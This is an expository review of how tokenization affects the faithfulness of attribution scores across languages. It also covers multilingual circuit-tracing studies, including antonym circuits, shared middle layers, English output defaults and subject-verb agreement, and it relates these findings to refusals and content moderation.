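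Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule. Hindi took 3.36 tokens per word with the letters-only rule and 1.32 with a corrected one. Raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95% changed the Nepali token count by 1.7% under the letters-only rule and by 33.9% under the corrected one. They found the letters-only rule in 63.3% of the popular text-generation models they classified. A high token count in Hindi or Nepali may therefore have little to do with grammar or a shortage of text. But the corrected rule is not enough by itself, since DeepSeek-V3 has it and still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word because its training text contained little Devanagari.

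The rule also cuts text in the middle of syllables. Chaudhary found that 55% of Llama 3's Nepali tokens begin with a vowel sign or similar mark that belongs to the consonant at the end of the previous token. A high attribution score on such a token applies to the end of one syllable and the beginning of the next.

A script raises the token count only if the tokenizer covers it poorly. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compared the same text from 12 South Asian languages in native script and in Latin letters. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the two versions took about the same number of tokens in most of the languages. With Sarvam-1, a tokenizer focused on Indian languages, the Latin version took 55% to 86% more tokens than the native-script version in nine of the languages.

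### When a word's score is split

Suppose a moderation tool flags a Turkish message that includes an English word, and a moderator wants to know why. The scores here are invented:

| Word | Token scores | Highest token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zehirlenmişlerdi* ("they had been poisoned") | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| *meeting* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the tool highlights the highest-scoring token, it picks *meeting*, though the Turkish word contributed twice as much. If it highlights the top two, it adds a fragment such as *hir*, which means nothing to the moderator. Summing the scores within each word correctly ranks the Turkish word first. Averaging them would not, because the average for the Turkish word is still 0.1.

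Summing works here because the six pieces contribute independently. If the researcher instead scores each token by deleting it, and the model fails to recognize the word when any piece is missing, the sum is too high. Deleting any one piece removes the whole effect, so each piece scores 0.6 and the sum is 3.6. Summed gradient scores can be too low, because positive and negative values within a word cancel. Ignoring the signs prevents this but favors long words. If every token gets 0.06 of noise, a six-token word scores 0.36 and outranks *meeting*.

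A single score per word also hides how much each part of the word contributed. In Turkish *git-me-di-m*, "I did not go", the second of the four parts marks negation. Negation can turn a threat into a denial, but a score summed over the whole word does not show whether the negation affected the model's output.

Thai and Burmese text has no spaces between words, so researchers need another program to find the boundaries, and its mistakes can affect the word scores. Some new tokenizers merge several common words into one token, and researchers cannot divide that token's score among the words. The model may also recombine a word's tokens as it processes them, as early layers seem to do with Arabic in a study covered in the next section. Later layers may then get the whole word from one of its tokens, so low scores on the other tokens would not mean that those parts of the word were unimportant.

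### Testing whether the scores are faithful

Plausible scores can still be unfaithful, so researchers need a test that doesn't rely on human judgment. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test of this kind across languages. It covers two kinds of attribution and seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1.

One kind of score uses the gradient and the other uses attention. Each attention head assigns weights that add up to 1 across the tokens it can read, and copies more from tokens with higher weights. Basu and Chakraborty averaged these weights over all heads and layers to get one score per token. These scores take little extra computation, but a head can copy a lot from a token without affecting the final answer. Splitting a word also affects its scores, since the fragments share a fixed total of weight.

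For each text, the test works like this:

1. Run the model on the full text and record the probability of the label it predicts, such as "positive".
2. Score every token and keep the top 20%.
3. Delete the rest, or replace them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, leaving out words that would give away a label.
4. Run the model again and calculate how much of the original prediction survives.
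5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size, and count how many of them the explanation beats.

The measure in step 4 is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

where $s$ is the probability of the predicted label and $s(\text{empty})$ is its value when the prompt contains no text to classify. Subtracting it removes any preference that the model has for a label regardless of the text. A retention of 1 means that the kept tokens preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means that they do no better than no text at all.

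Basu and Chakraborty give the example of a film review, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model rates it positive with a probability of 0.78, and the attention scores pick out *gorgeous* and *seductive*. With only those two words left, the probability is 0.72. With no text it is 0.50. The retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The two words beat 46 of the 50 random sets, which gives a win rate of 92%. If the other words are replaced instead of deleted, the model reads "gorgeous a seductive an", the probability drops to 0.61, and the retention is only 0.39. The win rate falls to 68%. (Two words out of five is more than 20%, so the example is a simplification.)

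Chance would give a win rate of 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call scores faithful when the win rate is above 60% and "anti-faithful" when it is below 50%, where a random choice of tokens would usually have been better. The test's main strength is its comparison with random sets. Deleting most of a sentence nearly always changes the prediction, and without a baseline that change can look like evidence that the explanation found the right words. In their English tests with deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method fell below 50%. For several short film reviews like the one above, Llama 3.1's gradient scores selected the word *a*, and the win rate was 0%.

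### Results in six other languages

Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on sentiment datasets in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, with up to 500 texts each. The table gives win rates for attention scores in five of the seven models, first with deletion and then with replacement. The English column is for short film reviews. A dash means the test produced no valid output.

| Model | English | French | German | Hindi | Chinese | Turkish | Arabic |
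|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61 / 52 | 16 / 24 | 49 / 52 | 65 / 69 | 58 / 50 | 30 / 43 | 62 / 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 / 52 | 81 / 82 | 39 / 35 | 45 / 35 | 49 / 37 | 73 / 70 | 63 / 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68 / 60 | 63 / 62 | 83 / 70 | 50 / 51 | 61 / 56 | 79 / 82 | 57 / 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 / 56 | 54 / 51 | 66 / 56 | 53 / 51 | 60 / 50 | 57 / 53 | 73 / 63 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62 / 54 | 67 / 54 | 43 / 12 | 65 / – | 56 / – | 49 / 51 | – / 80 |

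Across all seven models, win rates outside English range from 12.0% to 82.7%. Both extremes are in German, so language alone can't explain the spread. When the deletion results are averaged over the models, the languages differ much less, with about 54% in German, 57% in English, and 60% in Turkish and Arabic. If agglutination made attention scores less faithful in general, Turkish should not be near the top. English has no special advantage either, since Llama 3.1's scores are close to chance on the English reviews and far above it in French.

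The number of tokens does not predict the win rate either. GPT-2's tokenizer uses 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, yet its attention scores beat random sets 65% of the time. For French it uses only 1.8 times as many, and the win rate is 16%. With Llama 3.1, French and German have nearly the same token ratios (1.3 and 1.4), but the win rates are 81% and 39%.

GPT-2's numbers need caution, however, because Basu and Chakraborty report two different French win rates for the same attribution method with the top 20% of tokens. The main table has 15.8%, while a separate table on how many tokens to keep has 49.0%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Sampling error is an unlikely reason, because the stated 95% interval for the 15.8% figure runs from 11.2% to 20.4%.

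The Hindi figure may be weak evidence about Hindi. GPT-2 learned mostly from English text, so it may have been guessing, and an explanation can be faithful even when the model is guessing. In English, with one standard prompt, GPT-2 classified only 52% of the short film reviews correctly, barely better than chance, yet its attention scores had a win rate of 72.7%. With a shorter prompt, the win rate fell to 43.4%, although accuracy rose to 59%. Rewording an English prompt can therefore change the win rate by more than most of the differences between language averages.

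The method of removing tokens also matters. Llama 3.1's Arabic scores are faithful with deletion (63%) but worse than random with replacement (45%). Basu and Chakraborty treat 55% as the minimum for positive evidence. By that standard, the choice of method changes the verdict in 9 of the 39 non-English cases where both methods produced a result, and in 5 of 28 English cases. The most extreme English case was Llama 3.2's attention scores on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. Neither method is clearly right, because deletion leaves text unlike anything in the model's training, and replacement adds words that may sway the prediction.

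The datasets differ too. The French texts are film reviews, the German ones are customer feedback from social media, and the Arabic ones are tweets. To separate language from content, Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 English film reviews into French and German and ran the test again:

| GPT-2 | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts in the language | 15.8% | 52.4% |
| Translated English reviews | 37.6% | 34.1% |

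German is far ahead on the original texts but slightly behind on the translations, so ranking the two languages by the first row would have meant ranking the datasets. Both translated figures are well below GPT-2's 60.6% on the English reviews, which hints at a real loss outside English. But the English figure comes from a larger sample, and machine translation may have weakened some of the sentiment. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, language, dataset and removal method, and decline to rank languages.

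### Two earlier explanations

Earlier studies offered simpler accounts. They used relatives of BERT, a generation of small models that classify text but don't hold conversations.

To avoid the unnatural texts that deletion creates, Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared the scores that a method gives to the words of a sentence and its translation. They expected a faithful method to give similar scores in both. They trained two multilingual models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored the words in both languages, and matched the words with a separate program. Where several words matched one English word, they added the scores. For example, they compared the score for "8pm" with the sum of the scores for German *20* and *Uhr*. They measured how closely the two rankings of words agreed,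 with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation.

| Language | Agreement with English scores | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.41 | 77% |
| French | 0.40 | 76% |
| German | 0.38 | 74% |
| Bulgarian | 0.36 | 73% |
| Swahili | 0.27 | 58% |
| Urdu | 0.25 | 62% |
| Thai | 0.14 | 63% |

The correlation between agreement and accuracy is 0.83, so explanations seemed to be less faithful where the model was worse at the task. This would fit the scarcity account of the differences between languages. But the correlation comes from seven languages in two groups, and the pattern does not hold among the three languages in the weaker group. Thai has the highest accuracy of the three but the lowest agreement, perhaps because words are harder to match in a language written without spaces.

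The test also assumes that the model uses the same evidence in both languages. If a model relied on a verb in English and on a keyword in Thai, a faithful method would give different scores, and Zaman and Belinkov would treat that as a failure of the method. Their figures measure whether an explanation carries over to another language, but low agreement could reflect either a bad explanation or a real difference in how the model works. It could also result from a technical choice, since agreement for one gradient method was 0.72 or 0.06 depending on how they combined the many numbers for each word into one.

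Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared the two kinds of model in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi, and attributed the differences in faithfulness mainly to tokenization. A multilingual tokenizer shares its vocabulary among about a hundred languages, so it splits more words. For example, Spanish BERT keeps *defectos* ("defects") whole, while multilingual BERT splits it into *def*, *ecto* and *s*.

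One of Zhao and Aletras's measures divides the drop in a prediction after removing the highest-scoring tokens by the drop after removing random tokens. In French, it averaged 1.51 for a French model and 1.06, hardly better than random, for the multilingual XLM-R. The difference was reversed for mBERT, another multilingual model. They noticed that XLM-R's tokenizer splits many more words than its single-language counterparts do, while mBERT's splits only slightly more. The larger the gap in fertility (tokens per word), the worse the multilingual model did on this measure, with a correlation of −0.91.

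That correlation has only six data points, from three languages and two pairs of model families. The points form two clusters, one for each family, and the families differ in other ways. XLM-R is at least 2.2 times the size of the models it was compared with, and Zhao and Aletras found that larger models had less faithful scores. They also left out Hindi because it showed little difference in faithfulness, but Hindi could have counted against their explanation if its fertility did differ.

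Their tokenizer swap is better evidence. They gave XLM-R the French model's tokenizer, built vectors for the new tokens from its existing ones, and tested it again on French. On the same measure, attention scores rose from 1.09 to 1.39, most of the way to the French model's 1.57. The swap left the rest of the network's weights unchanged, though they then trained the model on the French tasks like the others. The swap also replaced a multilingual vocabulary with a French one, so it changed more than the number of pieces each word is split into.

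When Zhao and Aletras used a softer test, which disturbs every token in proportion to its score instead of removing a fixed share, the differences between the models almost disappeared. We would expect this if splitting mainly affects which tokens reach the top 10% or 20%, as with *meeting* in the Turkish message. In that case, much of the apparent loss of faithfulness would come from selecting tokens instead of words. But the soft test gave nearly every method a score only slightly above random, so it may be too insensitive to detect a difference.

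### Is tokenization the cause?

Splitting can certainly change which word an explanation names, as a matter of arithmetic. The French swap suggests that it also affected measured faithfulness in at least one language and model. The ICE results rule out the stronger claim that more tokens generally mean less faithful scores. But splitting could still have a modest effect in every language without it showing up in the ICE results, because differences between models, prompts and datasets are much larger.

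Zaman and Belinkov's correlation with accuracy can't separate the effect of fertility from that of model quality, because languages that a model handles badly often have high fertility too. Reducing the number of tokens also doesn't necessarily make a model better at a language. Chaudhary cut Llama's Nepali token count by 61% with a new tokenizer, then trained two versions of the model further on the same Nepali text, one with the new tokenizer and one with the old. The version with the old tokenizer predicted Nepali better. Because the two versions differ in quality as well as tokenization, any difference in faithfulness between them could come from either.

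A convincing test would vary only the number of tokens in a text, add up the token scores within each word, and compare each result with the result for random words. A study of Serbian in two scripts, discussed later, comes close to this for features but not for attribution scores.

None of these three attribution studies examined refusals or content moderation, and their results may not apply there. One or two adjectives often convey the sentiment of a review, but harm tends to depend on how words combine. "Kill" is harmless in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If a test keeps only a fifth of the tokens, that question may look violent, and the model may refuse it for a reason absent from the full question. In a language with high fertility, the remaining fifth might not contain a whole word.

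## Circuits for simple sentences in five languages

An attribution score shows which words an output depended on, but not what the model did with them. When a model completes *The opposite of "small" is "* with *big*, deleting either "opposite" or "small" will probably change the answer, so both words should score highly in any language, whether or not the model takes the same steps in French as in English. To compare the steps, researchers trace the circuit that connects the words to the answer.

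### Building an attribution graph

Anthropic's researchers developed the tracing method behind most of the results below. They found individual neurons in the feed-forward networks hard to interpret, because one neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that stands in for the feed-forward networks. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has only a few features active at once, but it imitates a computation instead of rewriting an activation. It takes what goes into a feed-forward network and learns to produce what comes out:

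$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}} h_\ell + b^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell \to \ell'}_{\text{dec}} z_\ell + b^{\ell'}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the input to the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$, $z_\ell$ lists how active each feature is, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The imitated output of layer $\ell'$, written $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$, sums contributions from that layer and all earlier ones, so a concept that matters over ten layers can appear as one feature instead of ten.

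With a trained transcoder, a researcher can build an attribution graph for a single prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active at each token.
2. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real network's. Nobody can interpret these terms, but they show how much the features leave out.
3. Fix the attention weights at their values from the real run. The effect of one feature on another is then a single number. If an "opposite" feature has an activation of 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to a "say large" feature, the connection contributes 0.6.
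4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features with related meanings by hand, such as several features for size.
6. Change the features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model.

### "The opposite of small" in three languages

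In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features. They gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, and the three graphs had much the same structure.

In the early layers, features at the word for "small" represent size, and features at the final token (an opening quotation mark) represent the language of the text. In the middle layers, features for antonyms become active at the final token. These antonym features and the size features together activate features for largeness, and the language features help the model express largeness as *big*, *grand* or 大.

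Lindsey and colleagues describe this as an operation (find the opposite), an operand (small) and a language. They tested the division by swapping each part separately:

| Part | Features removed | Features added | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Size | Heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
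| Language | Original language | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet adding them made the model produce the right French or Chinese word. This is good evidence that the model's representations of the operation and the operand are not specific to English.

The sharing was only partial, however. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. The other 10 of those 20 had too little influence on the answer in at least one language. All 20 can be used as warning signs, but only the 10 that survived pruning help explain the answer in all three languages.

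The operation swap also required unnaturally strong activation. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activation in a real synonym prompt. The swap began to work at about four times, and this threshold was similar in all three languages, which supports a common mechanism. The extra activation may have been necessary because the prompt still contained a request for an opposite, or because the model normally finds synonyms partly through features that the graph missed.

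The graph is missing a crucial step. The antonym features seem to lead from "small" to "large" by changing which tokens the attention heads copy from, but the graph can't show this because the method treats attention weights as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this as a counterexample that exposes a weakness in their method. They got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes.

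English is the default near the output, in that a shared concept tends to come out as an English word unless something redirects it. The shared features for largeness had a stronger direct effect on *large* and *big* than on the equivalent words in other languages. French and Chinese answers depended more on additional features that promote specific words in those languages. The English quotation-mark features worked mainly by suppressing other features that would have made *large* less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely.

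To see whether sharing extends beyond antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations. They computed the Jaccard overlap between the features active anywhere in each version. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Jermyn and Gurnee later found in *Features & In-context learning* that this overlap rises with the length of the text, possibly because of spurious activations. A longer paragraph gives every feature more chances to be active at least once, whatever the text means, so the pattern across layers is more informative than the size of the overlap.

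### Training with less English, or none

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sharing between languages requires a lot of English text, which Haiku's circuits can't show. The researchers trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the training data, and the other languages divided the rest equally. Another model was trained without English.

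For each feature $f$ of the transcoders, they counted the passages in each language $l$ on which it was active, $A_l(f)$, and calculated how evenly these were spread:

$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

$H$ is the feature's language entropy. Dividing by $\log 5$ keeps it between 0 and 1:

| Where the feature is active | Language entropy |
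|---|---|
| Equally in all five languages | 1 |
| Half in French, half in German | 0.43 |
| 90% in English, 2.5% in each other language | 0.29 |
| Only in Arabic | 0 |

For the feature that is mostly active in English, English contributes 0.095 to the sum and the other four languages together contribute 0.369. Dividing the total of 0.464 by 1.609 gives 0.29.

Entropy measures where a feature is active, not what it does, so a feature for commas could score close to 1. In the lowest layers, Harrasse and colleagues found features that respond mostly to one token but sometimes to unrelated ones, which inflates the features' entropy, so they relied mainly on the 100 passages that activate each feature most strongly.

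In all four mixtures, average entropy was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell toward the output. The model without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. A smaller four-layer model trained on simple stories did not have this pattern.

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that shared middle layers are a property of the architecture and do not depend on a dominant language. The model trained without English directly supports the claim about a dominant language. The claim about architecture is less well supported, because the four-layer model has the same basic design but no distinct shared stage.

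Graphs for single sentences differed depending on whether the next word carried meaning or was grammatical. For *Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four*, where the next word is "seasons", the middle layers contained multilingual groups of features. For *It was a piece* and *J'ai bu une tasse* ("I drank a cup"), where the next word is "of" or *de*, the circuits were mostly language-specific. An English explanation may therefore be more likely to hold in other languages when it concerns meaning than when it concerns a grammatical word.

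In the last layers, a few features were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Removing one language's features and adding another's moved the translated answer up the model's ranking, though making it the top choice usually took further adjustment. Dominant languages had fewer of these features, which fits with English being Haiku's default output.

Harrasse and colleagues also report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to other languages overlap with English-specific ones, but this result is hard to interpret. They call a frequently active feature specific to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature can meet this condition for two languages only if exactly half of those passages are in each, so the overlap should be close to zero.

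### Why the models did worse in Arabic

If the languages share their middle layers, the models' weaker performance outside English needs another explanation. Harrasse and colleagues looked for one by examining prompts that the models got wrong. The model trained on 90% English failed to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic. Its graph for the Arabic prompt lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in the English graph. The group appeared in Arabic once the share of English in the training data fell to 50%. Harrasse and colleagues argue that the model's answer depends on the relative strength of this group and a circuit that copies "men" from the prompt. Strengthening the group and weakening the copying circuit corrected the answer.

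This repair is weaker evidence than it seems, because Harrasse and colleagues tried a range of strengths and chose the ones that worked best. In another task, the model had to complete an Arabic version of *Football, cycling, baseball are all*, and strengthening a group of features labeled "say sports" made it answer correctly. But adding enough of a direction that promotes a word will make almost any model produce that word, whether or not a weak signal caused the original mistake.

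Their other explanation is that the layers up to layer 3 were taken up with reassembling fragments of Arabic words. Arabic words took somewhat more tokens than English ones (1.97 per word versus 1.53), and Arabic scored 0.10 on a measure of how well token boundaries match morpheme boundaries, compared with 0.42 for English. For example, the tokenizer split *al-radar*, "the radar", into *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*, so the first token combines the article with the first letter of the noun.

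More splitting was also associated with weaker connections from the input tokens to the answer features (a correlation of −0.82). After further training on Arabic or German, the early layers got better at assembling words, but in Chinese they got worse.

In the model with 20% English, every language had the same share of the training data, but the Arabic circuits were still weaker, so a shortage of Arabic text can't be the whole explanation. Arabic grammar may contribute through the way the tokenizer splits words, since Arabic attaches articles, conjunctions and pronouns to other words. But Chinese, which has almost no inflection, also had weaker circuits than the European languages. English, French and German share an alphabet and many words, so text in one probably helps the model learn the others, and this may matter as much as inflection.

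### Do models "think in English"?

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used a method called the logit lens. It takes the model's last step, which turns a vector into a score for every token, and applies it to vectors from earlier layers. When Llama-2 translated the French word *fleur* into Chinese, the final layer ranked 花 first, but the logit lens decoded middle layers as the English word "flower". Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, rather than that the model translates into English and then into Chinese.

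Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the input and output languages. In French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, the logit lens produced meaningful words in English before it produced them in the target language. Steering vectors computed from English text also worked better than vectors from the language of the conversation. The steering result is stronger evidence because steering tests an effect on the output and does not depend on the logit lens. However, it may not hold for every direction, since Yoo and colleagues found no such advantage for the English Assistant Axis.

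The antonym circuit suggests how English words could appear in a model's middle layers even if the model does not represent concepts in English. In Haiku, the shared features for largeness connect more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones. The logit lens reads out this kind of direct connection, so it could decode a language-neutral concept as an English word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features with English as the default output. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model without English, and it still formed a shared space, but this doesn't show how models trained mostly on English work.

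The answer also depends on the method of measurement. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activations in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The ordinary logit lens found the most English. A "tuned" lens, which is trained to make vectors from earlier layers resemble final ones, found more of the language used in the task. But this correction may also make the final language appear in layers where it was not yet present. The third method, which compared each vector with clusters of activations from different languages, also found less English than the ordinary lens, along with earlier mixing of languages.

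The results also varied by model, with English a much stronger competitor in Llama-2 than in Apertus, which is more multilingual. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so they cannot tell which method is right.

A shared middle layer can still encode which language a sentence is in. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained a classifier to identify about 200 languages from sentence activations in Llama 3.2 1B. Its F1 score was 0.91 in the first layer and at least 0.88 in every later layer. Translations of the same sentence into Portuguese, Spanish and French also grouped by language rather than content in every layer.

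This is compatible with shared features. Martins and Dunn averaged activations over whole sentences, which preserves what stays constant, such as the language, and blurs individual concepts. A vector can contain a shared concept and a language signal at once, and the antonym circuit needs both to answer correctly in French.

### Questions that take two steps

Producing an antonym takes only one operation, but to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model first has to identify the state. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's English circuit did this, going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced similar questions in Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons instead of transcoder features. Some of the neurons for "capital" and "state" were specific to English, and others were multilingual. A circuit found using only English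 prompts can therefore include components shared across languages.

Models often answer factual questions correctly in English but get the same questions wrong in another language. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, argue that the models still have the facts, stored in neurons shared between languages. In lower-resource languages, a common set of attention heads fails to route information to those neurons. Training only these heads improved the answers.

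In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for heads of this kind in two larger models, using questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For example, to name the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, the model had to get from Laver to Australia and then to Canberra. Kim and colleagues kept only questions whose two halves the model could answer separately in the language concerned. They then divided the relevant heads into a general set, important in all five languages, and an additional set for each language other than English.

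| | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| General heads | 70 | 42 |
| Additional heads per language | 8–31 | 28–87 |
| Average Jaccard overlap between languages' additional heads | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| Failures corrected by doubling the output of the general heads | 37–52% | 12–35% |
| Failures corrected by doubling random heads (average) | 10% | 5% |

The failures in the table are questions the model answered correctly in English but not in the other language. Disabling the general heads made the right answer 2.3 to 8 times less likely, while disabling random heads had little effect. Disabling a language's additional heads had a smaller effect, changing the right answer's likelihood by a factor of at most 1.4 in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen.

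The overlap between languages is tiny partly because Kim and colleagues removed the general heads before choosing the additional ones, which excluded the most widely shared heads from the comparison. Comparing all the important heads in each language would have shown much more overlap. The filtering also left very small sets of heads in Llama, where an overlap of 0.054 between Korean and Japanese means two shared heads.

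Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to general heads that contribute too little. But the size of these heads' output differed by only about 1% between correct and incorrect answers. The researchers acknowledge that the heads may instead send information in the wrong direction, which would be closer to what Sun and colleagues propose.

### Where the output language is fixed

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching to find out when a model settles on a language. They took sentences that a model translated well between one pair of languages, such as Hindi to English, and badly between another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied it from a good translation of a different sentence. If the control works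 equally well, the copied vector supplies something other than the content of the sentence.

The table gives the layer at which each effect began:

| Model | Output switches to English | Content carries over | Output switches to a closely related language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

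In Gemma, a vector from an unrelated sentence switched the output to English just as well as one from the right sentence. One layer later, only a vector from the right sentence helped with content. The same boundary appeared in a multiple-choice reading test, where accuracy rose from 22% to 71% between layers 16 and 17 when the vector came from the same question but stayed near chance when it came from a different one. In Llama, the switch to English was more gradual, so the stages are less distinct.

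Qian and Scherrer interpret the switch as an English default that the model sets before it has the content. But the good run in these tests was a translation into English, so its activations would carry an English signal even without a default. The best evidence for a default is that English took effect much earlier than other languages. Switches between closely related languages came late and rarely succeeded. Even at the most effective layer, patching changed Norwegian output to Swedish in only 12% of cases.

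They also tried to reproduce the English switch in Gemma with a few sparse autoencoder features. Copying the whole vector put 76% to 97% of the outputs into English, but using only the features left the share at its normal level of 5% or less. An explanation based on features can therefore miss a signal that strongly affects the output.

Models may rely on simple cues to choose a language. *OLA* (2026) examined prompts that mixed English and Korean without saying which language to answer in. Models answered in Korean more often as the share of Korean letters rose, and they tended to use the language of the prompt's final word. The second pattern fits the circuit in Haiku, where features at the final token help determine the output language.

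### From antonyms to refusals

This work bears on why a model might fail to refuse, although none of it traced a refusal in several languages. In a language with plenty of training text, such as Korean, the model probably represents a concept like poison with many of the same features as in English, but those features might have less effect on the answer. Half of the antonym features that were active in all three languages lacked influence in at least one, and the same could happen to a feature for harm. An alarm triggered by that feature would then work in Korean even when the model failed to refuse.

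The English default might also explain why gpt-oss-20b refuses in English whatever the language of the request. The decision to refuse may be shared across languages and expressed in English by default. However, safety training on mostly English refusals could produce the same behavior without any such circuit.

Refusals differ from antonyms in ways that limit the comparison. Models usually learn to refuse in a later stage of training, and neither the models Harrasse and colleagues trained nor those Qian and Scherrer tested had been through that stage. Whether a request is harmful also depends on how its words combine, as in the question about killing a frozen computer program, and models combine words largely through attention. An attribution graph takes the attention weights as given, so it could leave out the step that separates a harmful request from a harmless one.

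No one in these studies traced a circuit in Yoruba or a similarly low-resource language either, though these languages have the worst refusal rates. Qian and Scherrer did include translations into Kashmiri, but Gemma translated so poorly (0.13 on a quality scale with a maximum of 1) that copying almost any activation replaced Kashmiri with another language.

Researchers could adapt the swaps from the antonym study to refusals. They could find the features that lead a model to refuse an English request, then add them while the model reads a harmless request in Korean. They could record whether the model refuses, in which language, and what multiple of the features' normal activation it takes. The results would help show how much of the refusal circuit the two languages share.

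## A circuit for subject-verb agreement in 29 languages

The antonym circuit concerns meaning, and every language has some way to say "small" and "large". Grammar is a harder test, because a language may lack the very thing that a circuit handles. In subject-verb agreement, the verb changes its form to match the person and number of its subject:

| Subject | Spanish | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
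| I | habl-o | speak | shuō |
| you (one person) | habl-as | speak | shuō |
| he or she | habl-a | speak-s | shuō |
| we | habl-amos | speak | shuō |
| you (several people) | habl-áis | speak | shuō |
| they | habl-an | speak | shuō |

To produce the Spanish ending, a model has to find the subject and identify its person and number, whereas in Chinese it can ignore the subject. English is closer to Chinese, since a model that always wrote *speak* would be right for five of the six subjects. This makes English a poor place to look for the mechanism, because a circuit found there would show how the model separates "he" and "she" from the other subjects, but not how it separates "I" from "we".

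### Patching one head at a time

Gidi and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind subject-verb agreement in six open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Of the 29 languages, 24 mark agreement in the forms tested. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish do not, and English marks it only in the third person singular. Every prompt was a translation of "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense:" followed by a pronoun, and the model had to supply the verb form.

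They tested four pronoun contrasts (I/you, I/he, we/they and he/they). For each, they applied activation patching to pairs of prompts that differ only in the pronoun, such as *yo* ("I") and *tú* ("you") in Spanish. The clean prompt calls for the verb form of interest, and the corrupted prompt calls for the other form. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run, measured how far the prediction moved toward the clean form, and averaged over 50 prompts. Then they swapped the two prompts' roles and repeated the procedure.

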